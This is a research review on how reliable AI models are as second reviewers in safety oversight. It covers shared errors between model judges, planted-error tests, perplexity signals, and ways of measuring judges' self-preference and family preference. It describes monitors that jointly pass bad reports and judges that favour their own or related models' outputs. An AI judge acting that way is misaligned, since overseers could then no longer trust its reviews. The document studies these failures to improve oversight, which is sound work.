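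The researchers treat the 28 partially correct pairs as agreements. The models agreed on 343 to 358 items, depending on how many of the 15 incorrect pairs also matched, and 88–92% of the agreed answers were fully correct. On the 26 to 41 disputed items, GPT-5.2 was fully correct 13 times and Gemini 3 Pro 11 times. An agreed answer was therefore much more likely to be fully correct than either model's answer to a disputed item. But comparing the answers would have revealed only 38–59% of the 69 items on which at least one model was not fully correct. Many of the faults it would have missed were small omissions, such as a missing range.

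The paper's headline result is that at least one model was fully correct on 95% of items, but the counts in its table give 88% (339 of 384). Neither figure is the accuracy a user would get without further checking, because the user would not know which model was right when the models disagreed.

Agreement can be much less reliable when the question is vague. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 classified the academic disciplines of papers' authors. For the detailed categories, they matched the human reference 32.4% and 37.4% of the time, but matched each other 49.4% of the time. If these figures count exact matches, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one in at least 17% of cases, or at least a third of the cases where they agreed.

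### Two models accepting the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined false agreement among 15 models with downloadable weights. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The researchers counted how often two models both accepted a false claim, which corresponds to both reviewers passing a bad report. Rearranging the formula for error correlation gives

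false agreement = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that the error rates alone would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. In the 1,000-report example, each reviewer passes 40% of the bad reports, and the correlation between their errors on those reports is 0.25. The terms are therefore 0.16 and 0.06, so both reviewers pass 22 of the 100 bad reports. Halving the correlation would lower this number to 19. Reducing each reviewer's miss rate from 40% to 30%, with the correlation unchanged, would lower it to about 14.

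This explains why Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from pairing models of different families. They judged the claims with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to separate true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and cross-family pairs 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Correlation was lower across families with both types, but the rate of false agreement changed by about one percentage point at most. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

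Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that needs no answer key. It gives each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those, the test shows a false agreement rate of at least 6%.

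The test cannot detect the other four because at least one model has accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is a consistent answer. The test detected 71–98% of false agreement when the researchers used the models' own yes or no answers, but largely because the models said yes too often. After a correction for this, it detected 30–78%. On three of the datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the highest rate the test could prove was 11%.

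A safety team could ask each reviewer separately whether a report describes all the failed tests and whether it leaves any out. Two yes answers would contradict each other and need attention. However, the test works only if exactly one statement in each pair must be true, and a reviewer trained to answer consistently could pass it and still make many mistakes.

The same researchers tried to rank the claims that two models jointly accepted, so that a person could read the most doubtful ones. A simple method ranked each claim by the less certain of the two probes. Of the top 10% of claims in this ranking, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A detector trained on labelled examples sometimes did better on data similar to those examples, but it did worse than the simple ranking on new datasets. One model's activations were as informative as both models' together,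 so the improvement came from reading a single model better, not from comparing the two.

### Cross-model perplexity

A second model can also react to the first model's answer without giving a verdict of its own. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the second model read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds the tokens:

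cross-model perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × Σ log p(token)]

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(token) is the probability the second model assigns to each token, given the question and the answer so far. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 1 / √(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. A high perplexity suggests the answer may be wrong.

Gorbett and Jana measured how well cross-model perplexity separates wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers did about as well on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749 for perplexity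 on the same pairs) and much better on school mathematics problems (0.898 against 0.623). The main advantage of perplexity is that it takes less computation, because the second model only has to read the first model's answer, not generate its own.

Perplexity also misses most false agreement, where both models give the same wrong answer. For one pair of models on MMLU, perplexity was about nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as its average in the other cases, including those where both were wrong. On a set of trivia questions, another pair, whose two models were nearly equal in accuracy, scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. All seven models studied had at most eight billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to current reviewers.

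For a one-token verdict such as "pass", cross-model perplexity is one divided by the probability the second reviewer assigns to that verdict. It can distinguish an agreement with a probability of 0.55 from one with a probability of 0.99. A human could read the low-probability agreements first, but this helps only if the reviewers are less confident when they are both wrong.

### Confident errors that other judges repeat

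In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found many errors that were both confident and shared. They compared two *decision models*, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on work that humans had already scored against rubrics. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and no written reasons.

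The researchers took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each of seven sets of cases, 84 in total, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate for independent errors was 50%, estimated from how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human score. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors nearly as often.

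Many of Jev's confident errors may be disputed cases rather than plain mistakes. On work that several people had scored, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on cases where the scorers disagreed. Even so, a second reviewer would rarely have questioned Jev's verdicts on these errors, so a team that treats confident agreement as safe would have accepted most of them.

The Decider's results on learners' essays also show how finer scores can help. The language models gave 36 verdicts on essays that the Decider had confidently scored wrongly, and all 36 were wrong too. In 20 of them, though, the language model's score was even further below the human score than the Decider's was. Comparing exact scores would have revealed those 20 disagreements, although neither score was right.

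### Planted errors

A more direct way to find shared blind spots is to put known errors into otherwise sound work and see which reviewers catch them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopted this method after a panel of three model judges failed. The panel had checked questions for a test of knowledge about Taiwan, and a question was kept only if all three judges approved it. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the third 36%. The two lenient judges together could have blocked at most 9% of the questions, so nearly all the decisions depended on the strict judge.

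Approval rates alone don't show whether the lenient judges approved too many questions or the strict one rejected too many. Huang and colleagues tested ten candidate judges on questions with planted defects: a wrong answer key, a fact that the source did not support, or badly formed answer options. Every judge they considered competent caught all the defects. These judges differed only on subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting. The researchers then used one of them to check answers against their sources, and it rejected 256 of 2,939 questions.

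A perfect score may only mean that the planted errors were easy. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule or formula, in correct solutions. Four model judges saw each altered step and, separately, the original. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and not the original, so flagging everything earned no credit. None of the four flagged more than about a third of the conceptual errors, so two such judges would often agree that a faulty solution was sound.

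To test a pair of reviewers, a team should record which of them caught each planted error. Suppose it plants one error in each of 100 sound reports, and each reviewer misses 30. If the misses are independent, both reviewers will miss about 9 errors, so the second will catch about 21 of the first's 30 misses. If both miss the same 25, the second will catch only 5. The planted errors should include subtle ones and omissions, and the team should mix in unaltered reports to measure false alarms. A human should also read random samples of the real reports that both reviewers pass and, separately, of those that both flag, to find kinds of fault the team did not think to plant.

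The number of distinct errors matters more than the number of runs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 24 medical prediction models to look for planted flaws, examining each one three times. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each prediction model always gave the same result, so all three failures were on one flaw, the weakest of its type. The 72 runs therefore count as 24 independent tests in the study's analysis, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

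## Measuring self-preference without confusing it with quality

A model that grades reviews may be grading reviews that the same model wrote. *Self-preference* is a judge's undue favour towards its own text, and *family preference* is the same favour towards text from models of the same developer or line. Both are hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to estimate how much of the favour was deserved.

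### The raw self-win rate

The simplest measure of self-preference is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this share for 11 judges on tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. If the judge picked different winners in the two orders, the result counted as a tie.

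Models that were more accurate at the task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. A judge that often prefers its own answers may therefore just be good at the task.

Raw score differences also mix self-preference with differences in quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the gap between a judge's average score for its own text and for other text ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controlled conditions.

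### Comparison with gold judgments

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judge the same pairs of answers. They treated the majority verdict as the "gold" judgment and defined

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it underrated itself. Without the gold judges, this would have looked like slight self-preference by one of the two models, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

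The score has a simple model behind it. Let δ be how much better the judge's own answer is than the other one, b the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge picks the answer with probability σ(δ) and the biased judge with probability σ(δ + b), so

DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Because σ flattens out towards 0 and 1, the same bias changes the score less when one model is much better than the other. For example, when two judges were each compared with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B had a DBG score of 2.6 points (62.8% against a gold rate of 60.2%), and QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had a score of 0.6 points (93.0% against 92.4%). The first score is about four times the second, but if the gap in quality were the same on every question, the two biases would be nearly equal, with b at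 0.11 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.09 for QwQ-32B.

The gold judgments are also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with them on 74 of 100 pairs, and gave one model a win rate of 63%, compared with 66% from the gold judges. That 3-point gap is larger than most of the DBG scores that Chen, Wang and colleagues report for large models, so a score of one or two points is weak evidence about a judge's self-preference.

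### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

A judge can make two opposite mistakes about its own answers: it can prefer one that is worse or reject one that is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is really better. Let v₁ be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and v₀ the same probability when it is worse. Then

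net bias = (1 − a) × v₀ − a × (1 − v₁)

The first term is *unearned credit* and the second is *unrecognised merit*. Here are three invented judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Coin-tosser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own answer really better (a) | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Votes for own answer when better (v₁) | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Votes for own answer when worse (v₀) | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Self-win rate | 66% | 60% | 50% |
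| Unearned credit | 12 points | 12 points | 45 points |
| Unrecognised merit | 6 points | 12 points | 5 points |
| Net bias | +6 points | 0 | +40 points |

Judges A and B wrongly favor their own answers equally often, but B's net bias is zero because it also wrongly rejects more of its own good answers than A does. The coin-tosser has by far the largest net bias, although its votes don't depend on who wrote each answer. Its own answers are usually worse, so random votes favor them more often than their quality justifies.

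The DBG score is a net bias of this form, with gold judgments in place of the truth, so it has both problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that larger models show less self-preference. But a judge that chose at random would also score about 42 points if its own answers deserved to win about 8% of the time, which is plausible for a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B against Llama-3.1-70B.

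### Counting only the judge's worse answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues avoid the cancellation by treating the two situations separately. They keep only the comparisons in which exactly one answer is correct and compute

legitimate share = times the judge chose its own answer and was right / times it chose its own answer

harmful propensity = times the judge chose its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

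A judge's preference for its own answer is *legitimate self-preference* when that answer is better and *harmful self-preference* when it is worse. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 96.6% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both figures can be high because the first is a percentage of the comparisons in which the judge chose its own answer, and the second is a percentage of those in which its own answer was worse. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 comparisons and wrong in 5, and the judge chooses it 93 times when it is right and 4 times when it is wrong. The legitimate share is 93/97, or 96%, and the harmful propensity is 4/5, or 80%.

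The harmful propensity is more relevant to oversight, because a check is most valuable when the model has made a mistake. It was generally higher for stronger models, most clearly in mathematics and on exam questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, since strong models make fewer mistakes but more often prefer their own answer when it is wrong.

Another possible explanation is that a judge that has answered a question wrongly may not understand it well enough to judge anyone's answer. If it calculates 12 where the right answer is 15, it will probably prefer an answer of 12 whoever wrote it. The harmful propensity would count that as self-preference, even though the author made no difference.

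### Comparison with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues test this explanation with a control they call the *evaluator-quality baseline*:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's.
2. For each question, find other models whose answers are also worse than that opponent's.
3. Have the judge compare each of these answers with the opponent's, and record the probability that it votes for the worse one.
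4. Subtract the average of these probabilities from the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer.

The result is the favour that the judge gives only to itself:

surplus = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 points more than the roughly 34% it gave other models' worse answers. Most of its apparent self-preference would therefore have appeared whoever wrote the answers, though 20 points is still a lot. This result comes from only 20 questions, because the model made few mistakes.

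The researchers reproduced four earlier studies in this way, giving 54 combinations of judge and dataset. They used a one-sided test to check whether each surplus was above zero. The averages below weight every judge equally.

| Task | Judges | Vote for own worse answer | Surplus | Significant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 11 | 39% | 2.0 points | 2 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 11 | 49% | 6.9 points | 7 |
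| Programming (MBPP+) | 11 | 33% | 4.4 points | 7 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38% | 6.6 points | 5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 35% | 11.0 points | 3 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 3 | 32% | 4.8 points | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 33% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail, XSum) | 4 | 48% | −20.7 points | 0 |

This control greatly reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it. The surplus was significant in 28 of the 54 combinations and zero or negative in 21.

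*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg and colleagues, describes its headline figure of 89.6% in three incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of all measured self-preference, which suggests that most of it survives. In the body of the paper, the judges' own uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it on average, so most of it disappears. According to the plain-language summary published with the paper, the signature of true self-preference was absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

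The detailed results support the version in the body. Across the 50 combinations without news summaries, the surplus is on average 89.6% smaller than the original figure, so about 10% of the measured self-preference remains. With the summaries included, the average drop is 93.5%. The plain-language version cannot be right, because the surplus was not significant in 26 of the 54 combinations (48%).

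Even the 10% average is slightly awkward, because a negative surplus counts as a drop of more than 100%. The judges in those 50 combinations gave their own worse answers an average probability of 38.8%, of which 4.8 percentage points, or 12%, were surplus.

An average also hides which judges favour themselves. On MMLU, the surplus rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B had a surplus of 23.3 points on the same questions but −3.8 on MATH500. The control also reverses the DBG result for AlpacaEval, using the same data. Qwen2.5-14B had a far lower DBG score than Qwen2.5-0.5B, but only the larger model favours itself. Its surplus was 9.2 points, while the smaller model's was −0.2, as one would expect from a judge that votes at random.

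The method's main weakness is that two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. This was probably the case with the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 appeared to favour other models' losing summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. The other models were all newer and may have written better summaries.

Where answers are plainly right or wrong, a judge might still favour its own wrong answer because it agrees with the conclusion, not because it wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' answers that made the same mistake. They also tried using only models of similar overall accuracy, and excluding models from the judge's own family. None of these changes altered the overall findings, though the first two made the estimates less precise.

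### Different judges on the same text

All the measures above except the raw ones require knowing which answer is better. For most reviews nobody knows this, so researchers compare how different judges assess the same text. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out 178 requests that users had sent to an AI service for scientists. Three judges scored each result from 0 to 10 without being told which model had produced it. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models.

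For these two, the researchers calculated a difference of differences:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for the other models) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for the other models)

Subtracting within each bracket removes a judge's general strictness, and subtracting the second bracket removes the quality of the model's work as the other judges see it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average scores give

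(7.90 − 5.05) − (8.11 − 6.09) = 2.85 − 2.02 = +0.83

For Grok 4.5, the result was only +0.11.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own work 0.2 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored all the other work about 1.0 points lower. This affected the ranking, in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished first, 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, even though both of the other judges put Claude Opus 5 first.

The 0.83 may include some ordinary disagreement about quality. GPT-5.6 Sol's strictness varied widely, with its scores for the other eight models falling between 0.37 and 1.82 points below the other judges' scores. It scored one other model almost as leniently as itself. Brueckner and colleagues had no human scores to settle which scores were right.

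Pairwise comparisons need only one subtraction, because a judge that supports one answer more must support another less and so cannot be strict or lenient overall. But it has to be the right subtraction, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters*. They measured family preference among four families of open models, with 9,312 judgments and no judge assessing its own text. They describe the support that a judge from family j gives to answers from family c as

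support = 0.5 + quality of c + extra favour of j towards c

One measure of self-preference subtracts a judge's average support for the other three families from its support for its own. With four families, this equals 4/3 × (quality + extra favour), so the result partly reflects how good the family's answers are. In the data, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family. Comparing the judge's support for its own family's answers with the other judges' support for the same answers removes quality and leaves 4/3 × extra favour.

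The choice of measure changes the conclusion. By the obvious measure, self-preference was 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. The corrected measure compares how much support a family's answers get from its own judges and from other judges, and it gives 7.6 points for both families. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from others, while Yi answers got 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from others. Across all four families, the corrected figures ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

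*PRIMEAPE* adds human preferences to this kind of comparison, testing whether judges favour answers from their own model or family more than both human annotators and control judges do. This excess preference was 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0, so judges did not always favour models from their own family.

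### Three measures of the same eight judges

Different measures can put the same judges in quite different orders. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their clinical work. The same eight models then judged all the answers without seeing who had written them. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the eight answers to each question. The researchers computed three measures:

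rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

score bias = score from the answer's own model − average score from the other judges

own-answer win rate = share of competing answers that the judge ranks below its own

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The pooled result was similar when the judges had no scoring criteria or could see the models' names. The first two columns of figures below are derived from the win rates and rank biases.

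| Judge | Own rank for its answer | Others' rank for it | Rank bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
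| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra has the second-highest rank bias and the lowest score bias. It probably marks all answers strictly, including its own, so it gives itself modest scores even though it ranks itself near the top. Score bias omits the subtraction that the K-Bench formula makes within each bracket, so it mixes self-preference with strictness.

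Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but the other judges also rate its answers best. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely puts its own answers near the top, but it places them higher than the other judges do. A second experiment, with 200 simulated consultations, shows even more clearly that the win rate depends on quality. When the judges read only the first two turns of each conversation, Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first overall and its win rate was 72.6%. After eight turns, its conversations ranked last and its win rate was 29.9%. Its rank bias was positive both times, at +0.62 and +0.41. Across all the judges, the average rank bias in the consultations was between 0.53 and 0.62, with no clear trend by conversation length.

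Ansari and colleagues rightly use rank bias as their main measure, but a judge can raise its own answers only so far if the other judges already rank them highly. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at 2.0 on average, so Opus 5 could raise them by only about one rank, and it raised them by 0.97. Its rank bias is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but because of this limit, that doesn't show that Opus 5 is less biased. The pooled figure is also slightly inflated, because the other judges push a model's answers down when they move their own up. Measured against a neutral ranking, the average would be about 1.07 ranks.

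Every comparison between judges also assumes that the other judges are about right. A model may apply an unusual standard for medical answers both when it writes its own and when it ranks them, and so rank its own highly. If doctors shared that standard, the high rankings would be deserved. Ansari and colleagues have not finished the physician review that could settle this.

### Measuring it in a second reviewer

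Self-preference matters most when the second reviewer is the same model that wrote the review. This is by design in the Meta-Rewarding method that Silva and colleagues describe, where one model grades its own judgements. A second reviewer that judges the work without seeing the first review cannot favour that review's author, though it may still make the same mistakes.

The evaluator-quality baseline suits a second reviewer that grades reviews best, because a safety team mainly needs to know how often it approves a bad review and whether authorship makes this worse. In the 1,000-report example, the first reviewer passes 40 bad reports. Suppose the second reviewer is the same model and grades those 40 reviews. The team also collects reviews from a different model that pass the same 40 reports and miss the same faults. If the second reviewer approves 24 of its own model's reviews and 20 of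 the other model's, then

surplus = 24/40 − 20/40 = 10 points

Replacing the second reviewer with an equally capable but impartial one would reduce the approval rate for these bad reviews only from 60% to 50%. The remaining approvals would come from poor checking, which the team would have to address in another way. For judges that mark yes/no criteria, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divides such rates instead of subtracting them, which would give 1.2 here.

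Forty reviews of each kind are too few, since the 95% interval around the 10-point difference would be about ±22 points. Narrowing it to ±5 would take about 750 of each, or fewer if the second reviewer tends to treat both reviews of a report alike. Planting errors in the reports is the practical way to get that many, because the team then knows which reviews missed them. The team should also compare how often the second reviewer approves sound reviews from each model. If it approves a larger share of its own model's sound reviews too, it is generally more lenient towards that model, and the other model's sound reviews will cause needless escalations.

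Without known faults, the team can use the K-Bench formula on the scores that several second reviewers give to the same reviews. It needs at least three graders. With only models A and B, each grading both models' reviews, the formula gives

(A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)

for A, and exactly the same number for B. A result of +0.8 could mean that A favours itself, that B does, or that both do. Adding a grader unrelated to either model, or a human who scores a sample of the reviews, makes it possible to tell these apart.

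## Causes, reach and reduction of self-preference

A judge could favour its own text because it recognises the text, because it finds the wording familiar, or because the prompt names it as the author. The remedy depends on the cause. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly on computer code and answers to questions. None of these experiments had a judge grade reviews it had written, so the results apply to a second reviewer only by analogy.

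### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in 2024 that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it. They found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this idea by disguising the judge's text. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each answer. Each judge then compared its own wrong answers with other models' right ones. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the judge which of the two it had written. Judges tended to prefer the wrong answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

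Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the results for four of the judges, and its first two columns of figures cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Chose the right answer, original wording | Chose the right answer, two words replaced | Identified its own answer, original wording | Identified its own answer, two words replaced |
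|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms did not noticeably lower the quality of the answers. Human annotators rated the two versions of 500 answers as equally good. The change also affected judges much more when the altered answer was their own. But the figures only partly support the recognition theory. Mistral Small improved most, although it hardly ever recognized its own answer, and the other three judges' recognition rates fell by only one to three points.

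When each judge first paraphrased the other model's answer in its own style, judges identified their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng had expected this more thorough rewriting to reduce self-preference further. They conclude that when both answers have the same style, a judge picks the one it agrees with. This could also explain part of the 0.63 correlation, since a judge that has to guess which answer it wrote may choose the one it agrees with, and it will prefer that answer for the same reason.

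Style still seems to have some effect of its own. When the researchers attached each judge's own reasoning to the other model's correct option, the three stronger judges chose that option more often. They may have recognised their own writing, or their reasoning may have been more convincing.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, reports a similar link for code. When nine judges correctly identified faulty code as their own, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. When they did not identify their own faulty code, the ratio was 0.72. Here too, a judge may identify code as its own because it finds no faults in the code.

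### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so this preference would look like self-preference.

Familiarity does not fully explain self-preference on code. If it did, a judge would treat its own code like any other code it found equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs within the quarter that each judge found most predictable, and judges still wrongly passed their own faulty code 1.48 times as often as other models' (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was 1.03 for health advice and 0.94 for simple instructions, so little self-preference remained on those tasks. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

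### Being told who the author is

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues, separates the author's name from the text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times, so the selections contained no trace of a model's writing style. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind 51% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

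The same ten models first scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with no indication of who had made them. Judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher on average, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. The difference fell to 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores were excluded. Individual judges may still have been biased, because the effect varied widely between them and those that favoured their own selections could have offset those that did the opposite.

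In the second experiment, the prompt labelled a selection as either the judge's own work or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, while the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores under "own" and lower scores under "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under "other". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under "other".

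Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which are closer to the documents a safety reviewer would read. A model outside the test first rewrote them all in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Real model names had a different effect in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, where showing judges which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. A judge may not connect a product name with itself, whereas "your own selection" refers to the judge explicitly. A team should therefore leave authorship out of the second reviewer's prompt, and above all avoid introducing a review as the model's own earlier work. This takes no extra work, but it cannot remove a preference that comes from the content.

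### Similar models and trained students

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own (measured with CAPA), with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because better models earn higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were significant for all nine judges.

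For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

This may happen because the judge makes the same mistakes as the other model, rather than because it favours that model. A second reviewer could approve an unrelated model's bad review for the same reason.

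*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each responded to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of responses to train versions of two smaller models, called students, and had the original three models judge the students against each other. For each pair of judges, the *preference leakage score* measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

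| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini. Each score is calculated from only two judges, so it cannot distinguish between Gemini favouring its own student, the other judge favouring its own, and the two having different general preferences. The effect was not universal, because GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none.

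Other results do suggest that the training data matters. The score rose with the share of training data that the judges had written and was highest for the smallest students. The judges also had difficulty recognising their students' text, so a judge may not need to recognise text to favour it. Because developers rarely disclose all their training data, a team cannot easily tell whether one of its reviewers learned from the other.

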